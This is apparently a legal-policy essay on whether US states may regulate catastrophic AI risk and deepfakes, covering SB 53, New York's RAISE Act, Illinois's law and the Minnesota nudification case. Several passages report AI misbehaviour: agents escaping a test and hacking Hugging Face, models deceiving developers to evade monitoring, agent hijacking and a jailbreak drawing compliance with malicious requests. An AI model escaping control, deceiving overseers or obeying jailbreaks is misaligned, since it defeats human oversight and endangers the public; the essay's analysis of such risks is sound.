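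States also have their own criminal laws against weapons of mass destruction. California passed a law in 1999 against possessing, making or using chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, and its legislature called terrorism with such weapons a significant public safety concern. In New York, possessing and using chemical or biological weapons are separate crimes. These state laws exist alongside long-standing federal statutes on such weapons, including the one at issue in *Bond*.

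States also prosecute terrorists. A federal jury convicted Terry Nichols in 1997 for his part in the Oklahoma City bombing but did not convict him of murder. Oklahoma then tried him under its own law and convicted him of 161 murders in 2004. Virginia prosecuted John Allen Muhammad, one of the two snipers who killed ten people around Washington in 2002, under a terrorism statute it had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

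A state that may imprison someone for making a biological weapon plainly has some authority over biological attacks. A testing rule for developers is still more burdensome than a criminal law. California's law costs honest companies almost nothing, because no legitimate business needs nerve gas for murder, while a testing rule can delay a product that millions of people want. That burden is a good reason to examine a testing rule more carefully, but it is a separate issue from whether the state has authority to regulate.

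### What could displace a state AI law now

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to guard against catastrophic misuse, so a court has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act from which to conclude that Congress has taken over the field. The federal statutes on biological and chemical weapons mainly concern people who make, possess or use the weapons. A state rule requiring a developer to test whether its model could help someone make or use such weapons supports the purpose of those statutes, but *Crosby* shows that a state law can be preempted even when it shares a federal law's purpose.

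A new federal regulation under an older statute could displace a conflicting state law if the statute authorised the regulation. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national defence, to order AI developers to report the results of safety tests. That order is no longer in force.

Bullock thinks the scope of preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal policy. For example, a federal law that protected AI whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers could displace state laws on those two subjects. A broader federal safety scheme could justify displacing more, but it would be a poor reason to override state rules on self-driving cars. Congress need not follow this advice, but by this standard the little federal policy that exists today would justify little preemption.

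An executive order cannot fill the gap by itself. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying the troops needed steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The case concerned private property, but it shows that a president does not gain the power to make law by invoking national security.

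A later case concerned José Medellín, the Mexican citizen whose execution by Texas in 2008 angered Mexico. Police had failed to tell him that he could contact his consulate, and the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review such convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither a statute nor a treaty enforceable in American courts gave the president authority to override state law. The Court also described agreements like those in *Garamendi* as part of a narrow tradition of settling claims between countries.

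The president's order did not bind Texas, even though relations with Mexico were plainly at stake. The argument that an order about domestic AI developers binds a state would be weaker. President Trump's order of December 2025 directs government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but they still have to persuade a judge that some other law forbids those laws.

### When a state should hold back

A defender of the compromise can accept all of this and still argue that a state should not use its power over catastrophic misuse, because its mistakes would affect the whole nation. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an economic theory in which the most local government able to manage a problem should regulate it, as long as that government bears the full effects of its policy. When a product is sold nationally, a state cannot easily determine or account for the burden its rule places on people in other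 states.

If California required developers to publish detailed results of tests on dangerous biology, readers anywhere could learn which model was most useful for making a pathogen and which safeguards had failed. The information would remain available even if the state repealed the law. If California instead required every model to refuse most questions about viruses, a laboratory in Maryland could lose a tool it was using to design a vaccine. Federal officials with access to classified intelligence might foresee both mistakes.

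This argument supports the compromise better than premise 1 does. A mistaken deepfake law might put pointless labels on holiday pictures in Ohio until the legislature corrected it the following year, whereas a mistaken law on biological risk might help someone commit mass murder. If states should regulate only where the nation can tolerate their errors, it is consistent to let them require labels on pictures but not set rules for dangerous biology, even though both laws reach beyond their borders.

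A state's failure to regulate can also harm people in other states. If California doesn't require testing and a developer in San Francisco releases an untested model, people in Maryland bear the risk. Federal agencies can make serious mistakes too, and a single national regulator can delay a useful invention nationwide. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation more than safety requires.

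The case for states holding back depends on what a particular law requires and whether a federal agency is ready to do the work instead. It is strong for rules on which biology questions a model may answer, but much weaker for a duty to report serious incidents confidentially to state officials, because flaws in a reporting rule are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

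## State laws on catastrophic AI risk

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents, but don't dictate which biology questions a model may answer.

Governor Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the new law as the first of its kind in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law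 Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's governor signed his state's law on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that it goes further than the other two because it requires a yearly outside audit.

### What the laws require

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties. New York's legislators copied these definitions almost word for word into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's legislators did the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois Senate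 passed.

All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
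- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

The wording on human oversight excludes some of what people usually mean by catastrophic misuse. If a hacker closely directed a model while it shut down a regional power grid, the attack would not meet the definition, however much damage it caused, because a human was supervising. SB 1047 had no such limit for attacks on critical infrastructure.

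A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, responds to the danger, uses outside evaluators, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The laws set no minimum standard for any of this. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, since a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it.

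Developers may redact anything that would endanger public safety, national security, cybersecurity or their trade secrets, as long as they explain what they removed and why. This addresses much of the concern that disclosures under a state transparency law would show terrorists which model to use.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
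- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The table compares the three laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
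| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Developers with extra duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
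| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
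| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Charge on developers for oversight | None | Large developers share the cost | Large developers share the cost |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole law, if the federal standard also requires audits |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

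Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", but a developer that reported an incident on the tenth day would comply with California's law and violate New York's.

The laws are alike partly because the stricter proposals failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states enacted the modest bills that mirrored industry practice. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law contains no such ban. An analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.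 Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it.

All three states would defer to the federal government on at least some of these duties. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but a developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the standard violates California law. California could therefore enforce a federal guidance document that no federal agency had the power to enforce. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

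### A nerve gas attack in Fresno

Suppose a chemist in Fresno uses a large developer's model to help make nerve gas, and releases the gas in a shopping centre on 1 March 2027. Four people die and sixty suffer serious injuries. On 10 March the police tell the developer that they have found its model's instructions on the chemist's laptop.

The developer first has to decide whether the attack is a critical safety incident. The attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, so it meets the law's casualty threshold. If it had injured only 40, the law would probably not require a report. But the model must also have given expert-level help that contributed materially to the harm, and the company's lawyers might argue that the chemist could have found the same recipe in a textbook.

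If it is a critical safety incident, the developer has until 25 March, 15 days after discovering it, to report it to Cal OES. Under New York's rule, the developer would have three days from when it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If there are signs in the chat logs that the chemist hid a second canister, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the Fresno police or the FBI, within 24 hours.

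The report is short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Cal OES must review the report and, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, may send it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so the public might learn of it only from anonymized totals in the agency's annual report. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to order the model off the market.

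Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. If the developer missed the reporting deadline and had also switched off a filter that its framework promised would block questions about nerve agents, it would have committed two violations. The maximum combined penalty would be $2 million for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. If the developer had reported on time and followed its framework, it would owe no penalty, even if the framework was poor. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary injury law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

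A developer with $400 million in revenue would have the same duty to report the attack, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The same gap exists in New York and Illinois.

### SB 53's first year

The first well-known test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising, because three of the law's four kinds of incident require that someone be hurt or that damage be very large, and the fourth applies only when a model deceives its own developer. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

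This is a serious weakness, because incident reports are most useful before a catastrophe. Aviation regulators, for example, collect reports of near misses so they can fix problems before planes collide. Under SB 53, a company that loses control of its agents does not have to tell Cal OES unless the agents injure someone, cause a billion dollars in damage or deceive the company in a dangerous way.

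Employees may report dangers that their company does not, but the new protections in California's AI law cover few employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report legal violations. Illinois uses the same narrow definition, and the amended New York law has no whistleblower section.

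The rogue AI incidents changed Newsom's position. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had to consider mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

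California currently has two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors. A developer that passes such an audit can cite it in court if it is later sued over harm, though the audit does not decide the case. The other law requires AI auditors to register, starting in 2029.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest study of how California is carrying out SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, the public may face serious risks without protection. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking them.

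The Carnegie report calls the law "a critical first step" and recommends that California develop better ways to test and assess models, ensure that officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The report treats some basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

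This assessment is not entirely neutral, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose advice Newsom sought after vetoing SB 1047, and that group's report first set out the "trust but verify" approach. But John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from both think tanks counts in favour of the law's basic design, but it is not evidence that the law has made a catastrophe less likely.

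There has been little enforcement by which to judge these laws. No penalty under SB 53 has been widely reported, and California's November suit against OpenAI was for unfair competition and public nuisance. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. Cal OES must publish its first summary of incident reports from 1 January 2027, and the other two states' first summaries are due in 2028 and 2029.

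### Whether states know enough

Another argument for leaving catastrophic misuse to the federal government is that states are short of the secret intelligence, technical staff and money needed to prevent, for example, a biological attack. OpenAI's Jason Kwon made a similar argument in 2024, and the company still holds a milder version of it.

The argument that states should regulate only what they are able to judge could, if it works, make the usual compromise coherent. It would allow state deepfake laws and rule out state decisions about which models are too dangerous to release. A state prosecutor can see what is wrong with a fake video of a mayor but cannot tell from a model's answer about viruses whether it would help someone start an epidemic.

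But the three laws mostly do not require state officials to make such decisions. An ordinary lawyer can check whether a company has published its framework, explained its redactions and met a 72-hour deadline.

Checking that a company follows its own framework takes more skill. If the company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a virology test, an official has to understand the test, obtain the results and find out whether the safeguards were working. That requires technical staff and access to the company's records, but usually not classified information, because the company wrote the test into its framework.

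Illinois gives much of this work to private auditors. The developer pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, while the state gets a redacted copy of the report. This protects sensitive information, but Illinois has to trust the auditor's judgment about evidence its own officials may never see.

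The hardest questions are whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon and whether a company's safeguards are good enough. State officials would face the first question if a developer denied that an attack like the one in Fresno counted as a critical safety incident. They might face both if they accused a company of misleading the public about biological risk. An attorney general can hire expert witnesses, but some of the best evidence on either question may be classified.

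Before a release, however, all three laws leave these questions to the developer, which has a financial interest in the answers. A company could comply by adopting a weak framework and following it. Moses notes that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The objection about competence largely doesn't apply to these laws because they require so little. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, might prevent more harm, but New York would have needed far more expertise to enforce it.

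States are short of staff for this work, but they do have some. New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. California relies on its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which explains SB 53's reporting duties on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report show how strong the competition for experts is. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at Cal OES, but Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI. Kwon worried that states would draw experts away from the federal government. AI companies may draw more experts away from both, since they can pay more.

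Cost is the weakest part of the case against state laws on catastrophic AI risk. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of oversight, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford its share of a small state office. California's law has no such charge, so its oversight depends on the state budget, but the legislature could add one like New York's. A stronger objection is that three sets of officials would be paid to read nearly the same reports, though the states could reduce that waste by sharing the work.

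### Federal testing and the voluntary review

The argument from competence also depends on the federal government having and using expertise that states lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

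That year CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, using a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while comparable American models complied with 8 percent.

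These results are good evidence that federal testers can find problems. But the work mainly required skilled people with time and access to the models, so a well-staffed state laboratory could have done much of it.

The case for relying on federal experts is very strong for nuclear weapons. A tester may need to know how real weapons work to recognise a dangerous answer, and a state agency would not ordinarily have lawful access to that information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the country's warheads, has worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge and to build a filter for such conversations.

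The main weakness of federal testing is that it is voluntary. No statute lets CAISI force a developer to hand over a model or postpone a release. A company that distrusts the testers or expects bad results can decline. States can impose duties and seek penalties, though they have few people who could run the tests.

In 2026 the federal government also introduced a voluntary review of frontier models, and a watchdog group is challenging its secrecy in court. Some secrecy makes sense, since detailed test results could help terrorists. It is harder to justify withholding basic facts, such as which models officials have reviewed and whether developers fixed the problems officials found. Without those facts, state legislators have no good way to judge whether the federal government is already adequately addressing catastrophic risk.

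California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments. If federal testers count as third parties, a developer that used them would have to disclose their involvement, unless it could justify a redaction on grounds such as national security.

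## State laws on deepfakes

Since 2024, federal courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes and a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude pictures, so state authority over deepfakes is not as settled as the usual compromise assumes. In the Minnesota case, the Justice Department supported the challenger, partly on national security grounds. National security is also a reason given for the other half of the compromise, which keeps states from regulating catastrophic misuse.

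### What the laws regulate

Most state deepfake laws punish people for making or sharing certain kinds of fakes. Others put duties on websites or on the companies that make AI image generators.

| Subject | Example | States with such a law | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | Texas SB 1361 (2023) | Nearly all | People who make or share the fakes |
| Election content | Minnesota's 2023 law | 28 by late 2025 | Mostly people who share the fakes |
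| Use of a person's likeness | Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | A handful that specifically cover AI copies | Users of the copy and makers of some cloning tools |
| Labels and watermarks | California SB 942 (2024) | Few | AI generators with more than 1 million monthly users |
| The tools themselves | Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | At least three | Owners of websites, apps and software |

The Texas law makes it a crime to produce and distribute deepfake pornography. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that the statute barely defines distribution, so a prosecutor could in theory charge a website as well as the person who uploaded the video. Few states expressly require websites to act, but a 2024 California law requires social media companies to investigate and remove sexually explicit deepfakes within 30 days of a user's report.

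Most state laws on election deepfakes only require a label saying that AI made or altered the material. Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the run-up to a vote, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

Most states let people sue a business that uses their name or picture in advertising without permission, and likeness laws grew out of this older right. Tennessee extended the protection to the voice. A singer there can sue the person who releases a fake song, as well as a company that offers software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of people's voices.

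California's labelling law is a smaller version of AB 3211, the bill that OpenAI supported in 2024. Governor Newsom signed the law a few weeks after AB 3211 stalled. Companies with large AI generators must embed hidden data in image, audio and video files showing their origin, and must offer the public a free tool to detect that data. The legislature later delayed the law's start from January to August 2026.

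The newest state laws on deepfakes regulate the tools used to make them. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California had already passed laws against operators of "nudification" services, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Minnesota's ban also covers general-purpose products, such as a chatbot that can edit pictures.

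### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment stops governments from restricting most speech. The exceptions include fraud, defamation, obscenity and child pornography, but not false statements in general. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military medal. A fake video of a senator may therefore be protected speech.

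When a law singles out speech for its content, a court usually applies "strict scrutiny". The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Laws on intimate images can pass this test. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied it and upheld the state's law against sharing real sexual images of people without their consent. Election deepfakes are harder to ban because political speech gets the strongest protection, and satirists often put false words into a politician's mouth.

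The other main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. If someone in California posts a fake video of a candidate on Facebook, the state may be able to punish that person, but it usually cannot hold Facebook liable for leaving the video up.

Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and for intellectual property, and courts disagree about whether a state likeness law counts as intellectual property. In 2021, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided that such a law could count, in a suit by a television news anchor whose photograph appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. The federal appeals court that covers California had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. A singer whose cloned voice spreads on a social network might therefore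 win a suit against the network in Pennsylvania but lose it in California.

It is also unsettled how far Section 230 protects companies whose AI systems generate the images. The law covers information that someone else provided, and a company whose model generates an image has arguably helped create it.

The First Amendment binds Congress as much as the states, so it is no reason to prefer one government over the other. Section 230 is different, because only Congress can make exceptions to it. It also restricts state deepfake laws much more than state laws on catastrophic risk. For example, a developer that has to write a safety plan under California's SB 53 does not become liable for what other people post. Congress has therefore already taken away some of the authority over social media that the compromise gives to the states.

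### California's election laws in court

Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 in September 2024, less than two weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-made election content around the time of an election. AB 2839 allowed candidates and others to sue people who distributed such content.

The dispute began with a parody video that Christopher Kohls made with AI, which criticised Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, in an imitation of her voice. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Kohls sued that September. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, California argued that the First Amendment does not protect lies that cause "specific tangible harms". The challengers replied that the laws would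 make people censor themselves, and that California was treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts.

In October 2024, Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked nearly all of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video, and a label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

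In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, which does not let a state hold platforms liable for leaving up their users' videos, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

Of the two laws, only AB 2655 failed because a state had passed it. Congress could pass a federal version with an exception to Section 230, though that law would still face a free-speech challenge. A federal version of AB 2839 would be as vulnerable as California's.

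The same problem may affect newer bills. In March 2026 California senators were considering SB 1142, which would give large platforms 48 hours to respond when people report unauthorised AI copies of themselves, with penalties of up to $50,000 a day for platforms that repeatedly failed. The bill disclaimed any liability that Section 230 prohibits. *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, doubts that this clause would save the bill and recommends penalising the people who post defamatory fakes rather than the platforms.

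Minnesota's election law has survived so far on procedural grounds, in two rulings that did not settle whether it is constitutional. In December 2025 a judge denied X Corp. an early ruling against the law because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Two months later the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, refused to suspend the law at the request of Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

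### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In February 2026, three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make fake pornography of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt trying to recover and help find the other victims. Their testimony appears in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

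The legislature then passed HF 1606 with one vote against it, and the governor signed it on 7 May. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture or video, which means altering or generating it to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law covers only results realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person.

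*Nudification technology*, a summary for legislators (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), describes an exception for software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human who controls the result. This presumably protects photo-editing programs in which the user does the work by hand. Victims can sue the company for damages, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

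Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and its image tool Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists the First Amendment as xAI's only legal ground. The company accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent, but argues that the law restricts far more than that.

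xAI objects that Minnesota's law takes no account of consent. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves", its lawyer Robert Dunn told the judge, as quoted in Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. xAI also objects to the law's strict liability, under which a company can be liable for an image it neither knew about nor intended, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. xAI's rules already forbid users to digitally undress real people, and the company has sued some users who allegedly got around its filters.

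Klasfeld (2026) points out in *Saturday Rewind* that the law, unlike its federal counterparts, also has no exception for satire or other matters of public concern. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, were concerned about its reach. HF 1606 uses the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, so a realistic AI picture that put a fully dressed mayor into swimming trunks might violate the law.

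Minnesota replies that the law does not regulate speech. It says Grok Imagine is a tool, and the state is deciding which functions a tool may have. It cites court rulings that computer code for printing guns is not expressive, and that Congress may ban software for breaking digital locks. It also argues that a law punishing only the tool's users would often leave the police with nobody to charge. According to testimony from RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

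That practical reason is strong, but the legal argument has a weakness. A court has to look at what the picture shows to decide whether a company has broken the law, which is usually a sign that the law restricts content. If the courts accept Minnesota's argument anyway, it would also help states that regulate catastrophic risk, because a model's ability to help design a pathogen is a function too.

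On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law, but its arguments favoured xAI. It wrote that HF 1606 goes further than federal law, which already addresses many of the same harms more narrowly, and that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the AI industry. It also warned states not to "hinder American national and economic security" while the country competes with its adversaries over AI.

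The comparison with federal law does not by itself show that HF 1606 is invalid, since federal law may only set a minimum. The department's security argument was that burdens on AI companies threaten the nation, much as OpenAI's Jason Kwon had argued in 2024. That argument depends on how much a law burdens the industry, whatever harm the law is meant to prevent. Anyone who accepts it therefore has a reason to oppose burdensome laws on deepfakes as well as on biological weapons.

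Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend HF 1606 on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing, which suggested that it did not fear immediate and irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. The legislature had an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk before, that users of Grok's image tool had created about 3 million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

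Frank did not decide the First Amendment question. According to All Rise News, he described the state's reasoning that punishing users "after harmful images are circulated is not enough", but he did not rule on whether this justifies the law's restrictions. He said he might later consider a permanent order against the law.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell whether the judges expect xAI to win on free speech. In February the same court had counted delay against Franson, but she had waited more than five times as long as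 xAI. The October order is the latest reported ruling in the case.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images on request. The removal requirement, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), took effect in May 2026.

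To have an image removed, the victim sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image, states in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make a reasonable effort to find copies. It does not have to check who sent the notice or whether it is true. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the person who posted the image has no formal way under the Act to contest the removal, and that the Act does not penalise people who knowingly send false notices.

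Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove reported images before checking whether the reports are valid. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that such images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A politician could, for example, report an embarrassing but genuine beach photograph as an intimate deepfake, and a cautious platform might remove it. Passing a deepfake rule in Congress rather than in a state does not solve this problem, but it does help with Section 230, which might well have blocked a similar removal duty in a state law.

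The Act leaves much of deepfake regulation to the states. Its criminal ban covers publishing an image or threatening to, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private does not violate the ban. The Act has no rules on election deepfakes, cloned singing voices or watermarks. States can also give victims a right to sue. NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, notes that New York does so for deepfakes and that the Act does not limit such suits. It is less clear whether victims can sue under federal law, because a 2022 statute on intimate images does not mention deepfakes.

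The federal government also acts against deepfake tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department, with help from European authorities, seized web domains that generated nude deepfakes, citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Floridian Press' *DOJ Seizes Domains Generating Nonconsensual Nude Deepfakes*. Two months later it criticised Minnesota for going too far. The positions are compatible if the department objects only to rules on general-purpose products like Grok, but it would still be accepting a federal role against tools while asking a state to limit its own role.

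### Punishing people and redesigning products

A second Minnesota bill, *SF 5271* (2026), introduced in May, would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person. If a man in Duluth used Grok to undress a photograph of a colleague, a prosecutor could charge him under SF 5271, but xAI would not have to change anything. HF 1606 instead makes xAI liable, so the company has to change Grok.

The Texas law on deepfake pornography and Minnesota's election law mainly punish what people do, as SF 5271 would. California's labelling law and HF 1606 regulate how products work, as AB 2655 would have done for social media. Tennessee's law covers both people who use a cloned voice and companies that offer tools made for cloning.

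The compromise is easiest to defend for laws that punish people. States have long prosecuted harassment and fraud, and these laws seldom burden anyone outside the state except those who target its residents. But the same defence also supports state laws against making biological weapons, such as California's, because it does not depend on the harm being a deepfake.

For laws on products, the compromise would give states the more intrusive power. Minnesota's HF 1606 dictates what an image generator may produce, whereas SB 53 lets the developer choose its safeguards. A company can be liable under HF 1606 even if it tried hard to comply, and three fake nudes could cost it $1.5 million, more than the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. Anyone who objects to one state redesigning a national product therefore has more reason to object to HF 1606 than to SB 53.

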